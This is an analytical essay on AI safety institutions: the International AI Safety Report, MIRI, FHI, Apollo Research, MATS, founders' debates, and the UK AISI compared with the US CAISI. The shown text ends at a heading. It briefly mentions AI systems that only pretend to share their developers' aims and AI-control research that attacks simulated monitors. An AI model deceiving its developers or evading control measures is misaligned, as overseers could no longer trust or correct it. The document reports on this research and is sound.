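According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of the second edition's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy. The UK AI Security Institute houses the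 secretariat, which provides operational support (IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of chair | Governments elect the chair | The British government appointed Bengio |
| Governments' part in the text | They comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | They nominate advisers, who give technical feedback |
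| Last word on content | Authors for the chapters, governments and authors together for the summary | Independent experts led by the chair |
| Secretariat | World Meteorological Organization, Geneva | UK AI Security Institute |
| Timing | A full assessment every five to eight years | Full editions about a year apart, with shorter updates between them |

Leaving out government approval makes the AI report much faster to produce. A text that took five years to agree would describe AI models that nobody used any more. The chair's office has also issued shorter updates between editions, and announced one of them in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Leaving out approval also prevents delegations from deleting charts they find embarrassing. But governments have not committed themselves to any sentence in the report, and a minister who dislikes a finding can say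 that the country's nominee only offered comments.

It also makes the assessment depend more on Bengio. He has often warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems. People in AI safety trust him partly for this record, but it could also lead a sceptic to suspect bias in the choice of evidence. The large number of authors and the nominees from countries with opposed interests, including China, partly answer that suspicion. Avoiding policy advice should help too. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) states that the assessment makes no specific policy recommendations, though IISD's summary says it recommends several layers of safeguards. A government that wanted to accuse the assessment of taking sides would probably start with passages like the one on safeguards.

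The secretariat's position resembles RAND's at Douglas. Its staff work for the AI Security Institute, which tests models, and the assessment they support has to judge how much such tests reveal. The institute therefore has an interest in the assessment's conclusions. There is no sign that this has influenced the text, but Douglas's managers worried about how their arrangement looked even without proof that RAND had favoured their aircraft. A separate secretariat funded by several governments would remove the doubt, though those governments would have to be persuaded to pay for it.

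The AI report's standing may also owe more to its timing than to its chair or rules. Work on it began a year after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government, and its host country wanted to lead on the issue. Bengio has chaired both editions, so the report has not yet been through a change of leadership like the one that tested the climate panel. A new chair, preferably one with a different view of the risks, would give a fairer idea of how far the findings depend on Bengio.

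## Founders' accounts of independent AI safety research groups

Yoshua Bengio had a government's backing and decades of academic standing when he took charge of the International AI Safety Report. The founders of the first independent AI safety groups had no government backing, and some had no academic record. Most accounts of how they found staff and money come from the founders themselves, their funders or people competing for the same grants, so the author's interests matter when judging each account.

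### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute with two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had left school early and never went to university. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, but over the next few years he concluded that such a system might well kill everyone. Without a university's name to help him get a hearing, he had to persuade strangers by argument.

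For much of 2007 and 2008, Yudkowsky posted an essay almost every day, mostly about how people reason badly and how they could do better, with AI as a recurring example. In 2009 the essays moved to a new forum, LessWrong. The next year he began a long Harry Potter fan novel whose hero applies the scientific method to magic. Some readers became staff or donors. Luke Muehlhauser, who took over as executive director in 2011, had written for LessWrong, and his successor, Nate Soares, was a Google engineer who had read it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, read the essays, asked to meet Yudkowsky and became one of the field's largest donors.

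The novel also reached people who later worked elsewhere. Asya Bergal collected career histories from people in the field in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told her that he had read the novel at 14 and found LessWrong through it. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs a training programme called MATS, read the novel and LessWrong at school, but only began to expect advanced AI soon in about 2020.

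Yudkowsky's writing gave outsiders a partial way to judge whether his new group was sound. Someone who has spent fifty hours reading a founder's reasoning knows things about it that a list of degrees would not reveal. But the readers who stayed were mostly those who already found Yudkowsky persuasive, which made them poor judges of his blind spots.

People who wanted outside confirmation were harder to win over. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. He disputed its arguments and complained that it had few impressive endorsements or achievements for an organisation making such large claims. Muehlhauser accepted much of the criticism of how the institute was run. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research.

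Few of MIRI's papers appeared in academic journals, so when Karnofsky's later organisation, Open Philanthropy, considered a grant in 2016, it had to commission its own reviews. Its summary of one discussion likened the papers to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000, and a year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed a newer MIRI paper very favourably. A university group with a record of peer-reviewed articles would already have had much of this checking done, at no cost to the funder. MIRI's standing with its largest potential donor depended on a few specially recruited reviewers who disagreed with one another.

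In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research by default, because it feared helping people build dangerous systems. This may have been prudent, but it gave outsiders less work to judge. MIRI announced in 2020 that its main line of new research had largely failed, and it later turned to persuading governments and the public. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now relies on its founder's original skill, persuasive writing, but uses it to campaign against building superintelligent AI instead of to recruit researchers.

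### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had the credentials that Yudkowsky lacked. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from a new university programme on long-term problems that the author James Martin had endowed. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but Bostrom hired mathematicians, scientists and philosophers, and let them work on questions that few departments would have paid for, such as how a civilisation might end and how a machine much cleverer than people might behave. In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, described this freedom as a large part of its appeal. Perutz ran his laboratory in Cambridge in a similar way.

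Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the institute's ideas to a wide audience. Open Philanthropy awarded it about £13 million in 2018, and a group there that studied the governance of AI grew large enough to leave and become a separate non-profit in 2021. Not everyone who passed through found the freedom productive. Nanda, who was an intern there around 2020, told Bergal that his theoretical work had been "kind of useless" in its effects. (He was one intern, in a year of pandemic restrictions.)

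The institute and the university gave very different accounts of the institute's closure. According to its closing statement, the institute faced growing administrative obstacles within the faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, and Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy". Sandberg wrote that one administrator had counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

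A university spokesperson said Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided as a result to close the institute. The spokesperson praised the institute's contribution to a new field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. The spokesperson gave no detailed reasons for the closure, so the only detailed history comes from people who lost their jobs.

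The hiring freeze began in 2020, before the two scandals that some outsiders blamed, so neither can explain it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had funded related causes, collapsed in November 2022, and in January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. Both scandals may have made it easier for the faculty to let the contracts lapse in 2023.

Sandberg's report is more convincing because it also criticises the institute. He thought the institute should have put much more effort into university politics and faculty relations, and that it kept its informal management too long as it grew. The faculty may also have had an ordinary reason for caution, since a university that employs people on grant money remains responsible for them when the grant ends.

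Bostrom's freedom attracted researchers, but he had no written right to it and depended on the faculty's tolerance. Once the Future of Humanity Institute was not allowed to hire, a new grant could not help it. RAND faced a milder version of this problem at Douglas and solved it by becoming a separate corporation within about two years. The institute stayed inside Oxford for nineteen years, and the university's name had helped make it credible.

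### What recruits say influenced them

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023 it asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal published the counts for 329 people, including these:

| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
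| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| The Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Yudkowsky's writing was named about four times as often as the institute at Oxford. This fits the view that a founder can recruit through publications on a scale that a small employer cannot match. The institute also contributed indirectly, because Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there and several of its staff wrote books and started groups that influenced others. The low figure for MATS mostly reflects how new it was, since the survey captured effects from about 2020 to 2022.

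Bergal uses the survey to argue for "capacity-building", meaning courses, student groups, workshops and other work that brings people into the field. In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Her basic argument is that if someone with a forty-year career ahead spends a few months persuading an equally able friend to join for life, the field gains nearly two careers' work instead of one. The gain shrinks if the friend would probably have joined anyway.

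Bergal works on the team that makes these grants. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She acknowledges that her colleagues ran the survey, that some respondents came through organisations they funded, and that she picked the career histories herself. The survey reached only people who had entered the field or were close to it, so if a student group recruited one person and put off five others, only the recruit would appear in the table.

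People can also act on the ideas in unwelcome ways. A former MIRI recruiter, who helped at workshops for programmers between 2018 and 2020, recalled that the participant whose career changed most clearly had no interest in AI safety at first. A few months after deciding to work on it, that person took a job making OpenAI's models more capable.

### Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

Several of the influences in Bergal's article helped bring Marius Hobbhahn into the field. Someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science, computer science and then machine learning, and in 2022 a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him start safety research alongside his doctorate. He told Bergal that he had no excuses after the grant, because he no longer had to worry so much about money or a stable career.

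In early 2023 Hobbhahn paused his doctorate and joined MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. There he concluded that the most serious danger was an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and that nobody was building tests for it. He used the programme to run experiments and find his first colleagues, then started Apollo Research in London with philanthropic money. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him. Hobbhahn says that Apollo would certainly not exist without MATS.

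A few months later, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that others should do the same. He wrote that it is normally wiser to join an existing organisation than to start one, but Apollo's first hiring round had attracted so many good applicants that he thought the rejected ones could staff a handful of new groups. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one was for those who would need up to half a year and a good mentor.

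Hobbhahn said he had no formal method for these numbers. He based them on his impressions of applicants to Apollo, training programmes and the large AI companies. The same person may apply to all of them, so adding up rejections would count some people several times. He also warned that his article was "certainly biased", because he had just founded the kind of organisation he was recommending.

His second argument was about scale. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on making AI systems safe, compared with about 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo space programme. Matching those projects would require roughly a thousandfold increase. He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years and doubted that existing groups could manage it. The comparison is weak because most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories for a product that physicists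 had already specified, while Los Alamos employed only a few thousand people. An AI safety group that does not yet know what to build has no obvious use for a comparable workforce.

Hobbhahn's argument about the consequences of failure is better. If a new group closes after a year, its staff have learned something and can apply elsewhere, and many of them would otherwise have done no safety work. On this view, funders could tolerate more than half of new groups failing. He proposed funding teams of up to five people for a year, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person, and advised founders to test a group of two to five people for six months before making it permanent.

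Hobbhahn recognised that some failures do more harm than wasting the grant. OpenAI had received a large early donation from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the main companies racing to build advanced AI. He thought funders could limit this danger by choosing leaders with a record of caring about safety, and pointed out that a group with less than about $50 million could not train a leading model. But a small group can do harm without training a model, for example by reassuring people with a test that doesn't work.

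### Should founders be researchers?

By 2025 the disagreement had moved from whether the field needed more groups to who should start them. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd complained that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organisations, so talented founders drift towards research or leave. He also thought that the sceptical, cautious temperament that makes people worry about AI rarely leads them to start companies, so the field has to make an effort to attract founders.

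Kidd supported this with growth figures from MATS. Applications from would-be mentors were rising by 50 per cent a year, while the number of researchers in the field was rising by only 25 per cent. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 25 per cent a year it would become about six times larger, and his target required growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year. He argued that only new organisations and training programmes could produce that growth.

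Kidd has an obvious interest in this conclusion. He was a quantum physicist before he became co-executive director of MATS, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, and is more a builder than a researcher. He declared the conflict of interest, called his article a set of "hot takes" with less support than he would like, and disclosed that he had written it with ChatGPT. The way he was received may also have influenced his view. Elsewhere, he recalled being told in his first month that newcomers must work out "what tier of god-tier" they are.

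The longest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He also wanted more people to start organisations, but thought the best ones came from people who wrote a lot and developed their own picture of the problem while running the organisation. "We don't have the forces of the market on our side," he wrote. A founder who backs the wrong research may go on receiving grants for years, so leaders have to rely on their own judgement to correct their mistakes. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic book chapter, describes the same lack of useful feedback among the field's donors.

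Another commenter went further, arguing that without customers, safety groups get their feedback from funders, AI companies and the opinions of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, many of whom work for those companies. A founder whose talent is for growth, the commenter said, will follow that feedback and end up doing what the companies or the largest funder already like. The commenter had more hope for researchers who reluctantly start an organisation because they see work they cannot do alone.

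Nanda, who also replied, thought that founding an AI safety group is very hard because the founder must keep making difficult judgements with no mentor to defer to and little clear feedback. He recommended it only after some experience in the field, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Somebody asked whether Apollo had had one, and was pointed to its chief operating officer, who had long experience of business but apparently none of AI safety. Hobbhahn had been doing safety research for only about a year, so Apollo looks like a counterexample, unless his doctorate in machine learning counts as experience.

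Kidd replied to Nanda by citing Nanda's own career. Nanda had published relatively little and had hardly mentored anyone when MATS first invited him to be a mentor, and he went on to become one of the most influential mentors in the field. Kidd accepted that researchers should found research groups, but he wanted room for other founders in training, advocacy and products, and thought they could learn on the job.

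These critics have interests too. Habryka advises would-be founders to write in public, and people earn status on his forum by writing. Nanda was asked whether success in research matters, and he is a successful researcher himself. Kidd's list of successful founders gives the critics some support, because he notes that many of these founders, including Yudkowsky, Hobbhahn and METR's Beth Barnes, work in research-heavy roles. He attributes this to the field rewarding technical prestige, but the list fits equally well with the idea that research judgement made them succeed, and it includes no failed founders for comparison. Goodall's finding about university heads also somewhat supports the critics, though it concerns long-established institutions.

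One critic accused MATS of replacing mentors who worked on the real problems with others who worked on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that a selection committee with experts in their field had helped to make a hard decision. The critic then said that MATS was the most impressively run organisation he had come across. Both of his judgements could be correct, because running a programme well and choosing the right problems are separate skills. A group can have both skills if it pairs a researcher with an experienced manager and gives the researcher a real say in its direction.

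### MATS and its acceptance rate

The argument became most heated over whether growth had lowered the quality of the people MATS trains. Kidd wrote that the programme's bar had risen every time for four years. Habryka found this astonishing. He thought the typical participant had been getting steadily worse, and that by the end of a programme half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

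Kidd responded that MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7 per cent among people who completed every stage of the application. The acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100 per cent in summer 2022 to 27 per cent for the winter 2026 programme.

An acceptance rate is the number of places divided by the number of applications. It falls when more people apply, whoever they are. Suppose a programme has 100 places and its selectors make some mistakes. The numbers below are invented, apart from the two acceptance rates:

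| | 2022 | 2025, fewer mistakes | 2025, more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Weak applicants | 200 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Acceptance rate | 33% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Strong applicants admitted | 70 | 79 | 58 |
| Weak applicants admitted | 30 | 21 | 42 |

In 2022 the selectors wrongly admit 15 per cent of the weak applicants. If they admit only 1 per cent in 2025, the cohort is better than in 2022, but if they admit 2 per cent, it is worse. The acceptance rate is the same in both 2025 cases.

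Habryka worried that as a programme becomes a route to well-paid jobs, it draws applicants who are good at looking suitable. One would expect the acceptance rate to fall if that were happening, but also if the programme were improving and drawing more applicants, so a falling rate neither refutes nor proves his concern. Kidd agreed that the figure was not a rebuttal by itself and said he had wanted to give the full picture.

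The two men also meant different things by quality. Kidd cited rising scores on a coding test, better ratings from mentors and better job placements. Habryka cared much more about whether participants understood the dangers of AI well enough to choose what to work on. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted programming skill, which the participants had. Kidd accepted that MATS had moved from theory towards experiments, and approved of participants spending more time on them.

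A participant who attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes thought the average quality of participants had slipped slightly, but remembered the earlier programme as having more very impressive people and more very weak ones. If that is typical, Kidd could be right about the ordinary participant even though the programme produced fewer outstanding ones, who may matter most to a research field. This account is one person's memory of two groups, and Habryka's impression is based on the participants he happened to meet.

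Employers want to know whether the programme's graduates make good staff, which admissions figures can't show. A better test would be to have the same experienced researchers judge work from several years' participants without knowing the year, and then to follow the participants' careers. MATS tracks careers, and according to its data, eight alumni work in safety for every one making AI more capable. That ratio depends on how MATS classifies people who do safety work at companies competing to build stronger models.

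### The first year

Hobbhahn had worried that operations, such as payroll, contracts, offices and accounts, would hold Apollo back, but in a 2023 article he said he no longer thought so after starting it. He said that plenty of capable people wanted the work, and that established charities could handle some of it as fiscal sponsors, receiving grants and employing staff for projects with no legal status of their own. He thought earlier groups had struggled to hire for operations because they had described the job as everything nobody else wanted to do.

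The founder of Formation Research, a much smaller group in London, had a similar experience. The group began after the founder finished an introductory course run by BlueDot Impact and ticked a box to express interest in starting an organisation. BlueDot gave a small grant and eight weeks of help, and a specialist firm handled the fiscal sponsorship and contracts, so legal work took only about 5 per cent of the founder's time. Even so, solid progress took around nine months of full-time work, and about a year and a half after the start the founder was still recruiting a founding team. Accounts like this are valuable because most founders who write about their first year have already succeeded.

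The same founder asked a few trusted people to act as unofficial trustees and meet for an hour each quarter. Some later joined the legal board, after showing that they gave useful advice. This arrangement lets a founder test potential board members with little effort before they have any power. But founders are likely to choose people who are easy to get along with, and those people may hesitate to remove the founder if things go badly.

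An operations specialist with twelve years' experience in other kinds of non-profit takes a less relaxed view than Hobbhahn, and argues that researchers who found groups put off setting up a board, financial controls and clear rules on who decides what until a funder or a quarrel forces them to act. The specialist says these founders also tend to hire another researcher first, even though hiring someone to run the organisation would free more of their time. The specialist has an interest in selling this kind of help and admits to being new to AI safety. Even so, the advice is consistent with Yang and Aldrich's finding that new businesses failed less often when their owners had signed an ownership agreement.

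Many good people applied to Apollo, but by Hobbhahn's account people who could lead research and teach others were scarce, because the large AI companies had already hired most of them. He thought new groups should let fairly junior people learn to lead, starting by repeating or extending other people's work. Nanda's doubts apply to this approach, because a junior leader with junior staff may take a long time to find out that their project is poor. Hobbhahn also argued that a young organisation can recruit people who would not work on independent grants, since few people with a family or an established career will live on short-term funding.

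Raising money takes more of a founder's attention than these accounts of operations suggest. *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (Chen, 2026) is a conversation between Austin Chen and Habryka about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Tallinn. Chen, who had applied, called the fund's application the most complicated he had ever seen. Applicants had to give answers in several forms. To be eligible for the main round, which takes place once a year, they also had to request a fast preliminary grant and explain why they needed the money quickly.

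In the latest round, the fund stopped making fast grants to advocacy organisations. Habryka estimated that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 groups that had been counting on it. He was planning a competing system when he made the estimate, so he had a reason to stress the fund's faults. A new charity with four salaries to pay may not be able to wait six months for a grant, as a large one can. Chen also praised the fund for giving unrestricted grants.

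Incubators offer founders money, advice and introductions in their first months. Kidd wants more of them, and credits a workshop run by Habryka's organisation with giving him the contacts that let MATS grow. Habryka told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people against starting an incubator, usually because they had never produced anything valuable in the field where they meant to guide others. He made an exception for Chen, who was launching an incubator for software projects and had built some himself.

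Chen suggested that selling something would give founders feedback that grants do not, since a paying customer has found at least some value in the work. Hobbhahn had also recommended looking for venture capital, but warned that investors would eventually expect a product. The customers with the most money for AI safety work are often the AI companies, however. Habryka, replying to Kidd, feared that young founders would end up selling those companies practice tasks for training their models while still calling it safety work.

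## The British and American government institutes compared

A government institute does not depend on philanthropic grants, but the government can cut its budget, rename it or replace its director. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in early November 2023 and gave them much the same job, testing advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Three years later the British institute had more money than before and was briefing the prime minister, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Britain's first leaders may explain some of the difference, but the two governments also wanted different things.

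### Britain's early start

The British institute began as a taskforce. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised it £100 million in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair in June. Hogarth was a technology investor who co-wrote a yearly review of AI research. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the Financial Times urging governments to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". He answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so he could get decisions without first persuading several layers of officials.

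The taskforce's advisory board included the AI researchers Bengio and Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Hogarth knew researchers and investors. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant from the prime minister's private office who knew how to get things done in government, ran the organisation day to day as its first director.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and Sunak made the taskforce permanent as UK AISI. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, that by February 2024 the institute had started testing models before release and had 23 technical researchers. Its senior recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI and two Oxford professors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield.

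The most prominent was Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted whether the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". After Irving joined, Hogarth cited him and the other three when recruiting, telling researchers who wanted to work with such people to apply.

Not all of the early appointments lasted. David Krueger, an academic who had helped set up the taskforce, returned to university work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had moved to a looser arrangement by February. Hogarth described both changes warmly, but people in his position nearly always do, so his report is little help in judging whether either involved a disagreement.

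UK AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many of them gave up packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), though the newspaper did not say how many. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, also gave up money by selling his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked like it might soon be worth $900 billion.

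### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured progress mainly by the total years his staff had spent working on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The total rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. Governments had very few people who understood these systems, and a minister could see from one number whether that was changing. The measure also discouraged the institute from filling its posts with generalists.

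But the total years of experience go up even if nobody joins. A team of 23 gains almost two years every month, so if the count covered only the 23 technical researchers, about four of the 18 extra years came from two months passing. The total is also the same for one person with twenty years' experience as for twenty people with one year each. And because it is a net figure, it can rise while the best people are leaving.

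The measure of frontier experience leaves out other skills the institute needed. It doesn't count a microbiologist who can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, or a civil servant who can get a warning to the right minister. Most people with frontier experience got it at the companies whose models the institute tests, so the measure also counts every tie to those companies as a gain.

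Above all, it measures the institute's inputs rather than its results. A more useful figure would be the share of reported flaws that developers fixed. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. UK AISI could count how often they succeed and how long it takes them.

### Irving's account

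Irving described his time at the institute in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written shortly before he left. He had expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he cared about needed the companies' computers and access to their models. He now calls this "a bad take". He writes that some work goes more smoothly inside a company, but that the companies' safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink.

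Irving's example is AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause it. When UK AISI began to study this, no developer had such safeguards, so the researchers had to simulate defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using some monitoring of this kind, though Irving does not claim that the institute caused it.

Another reason he joined UK AISI was that it was part of a government. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the promises that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. He thinks governments can do a lot to coordinate developers, and he had access to very senior officials who wanted to understand AI. His reasons concern the institute's position in government more than the people who ran it, and he does not mention Hogarth.

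Irving is leaving for family reasons. He plans to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, start a non-profit research group and continue advising the institute. His article asks experienced research directors to apply for his post, so he had a reason to describe the institute favourably.

He writes that when people in government get results from the freedom to do things differently, they tend to be given more of it, and he thinks that friction with the rest of government has in many ways fallen. This is plausible, and he was in a good position to see it. But UK AISI had its money and its access to the prime minister before it had produced anything, so results can only have preserved or extended a freedom that politicians granted at the start. The American institute's freedom shrank even though it also produced results.

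### The American institute under Kelly

The Biden administration put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. In February 2024 it named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. Kelly was a White House economic adviser who had helped write Biden's 2023 executive order on AI but was not an AI researcher.

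Christiano, who had sat on the British advisory board, joined her in April as head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had helped develop the now standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He had later founded the research group that produced METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. To take the job, he gave up a seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

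In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that the agency's reputation for objectivity would suffer because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. They also complained that the hiring had been rushed. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources, which is too few to show how widespread the objections were. The Commerce Department appointed him anyway, and no mass resignation became public.

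Kelly's institute did well in its first year with about $10 million, a small fraction of UK AISI's funding. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The institutes were then about level on the most basic test of an evaluator's standing, which is whether developers give it access to their models.

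On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Kelly left in February. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Two changes of name

Britain had also dropped the word "safety" by then. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced the Conservatives the previous July, announced that UK AISI would become the AI Security Institute. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*).

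Hogarth supported the change, and Sims quotes him as saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". This slightly overstated the early focus on security, because his progress report a year earlier had listed AI's effects on individuals and society as one of four areas for testing. The institute still continued that work, and later published a large study in the journal Science on how AI models persuade people.

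The British institute also kept its people after the change of government. Eight months later, in March 2025, the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page still listed Hogarth, Ilott, Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Gal. The American institute's purpose changed along with its name. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, the Trump administration shifted the institute's emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, and asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review instead of requiring tests.

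### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was out within a week. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Commerce picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he held the job for four days.

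Both versions could be true, because Commerce did not explain why it changed its mind. The Post's explanation fits the timing better, since Burns's qualifications could hardly have changed in a week.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such problem. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and worked for more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security, and kept them in place for nearly three weeks. Fall took part in talks with the company's executives about restoring access, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Commerce's teams led the technical discussions, which also included the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two White House offices (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)).

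CAISI therefore played a real part in the year's biggest AI dispute. But in July, the month Fall resigned, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. It named Commerce as a participant and left CAISI out, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* pointed out.

The administration gave no reason for Fall's resignation. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but Commerce's April statement called Fall the next director, and the part that news outlets quoted did not mention a short term. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

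### Who runs the American centre now

By November it had still not done so. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the head of NIST was still doubling as acting director, and that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term, "super intelligence", so CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in less than two years.

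It is unclear who runs the centre. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

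On 4 October Trump announced a separate White House policy body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. It has no announced role in testing models. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the financial markets regulator. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and a senior Pentagon research official. None of the members is from CAISI or NIST.

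Clayton also leads a working group that has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role in oversight, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). By late November he was also temporarily running the national cyber director's office, until the Senate votes on a permanent head. If the plan to move the three officials goes ahead, one of their two reporting lines would currently lead to him.

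Officially, CAISI tests models and Clayton's group advises on what the government should do about them, but CAISI's senior staff may answer to two White House offices while its acting director answers to Lutnick. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, while others feared that officials would soften or bury its findings to suit the AI industry.

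The American arrangement is worrying because it is informal and the centre has stopped publishing. If a White House official asked the staff to drop a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare with whatever the centre released. Closeness to power is not a problem by itself. RAND needed senior allies in the Air Force to get its studies read, and UK AISI has had access to the prime minister since it began.

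### Who runs the British institute now

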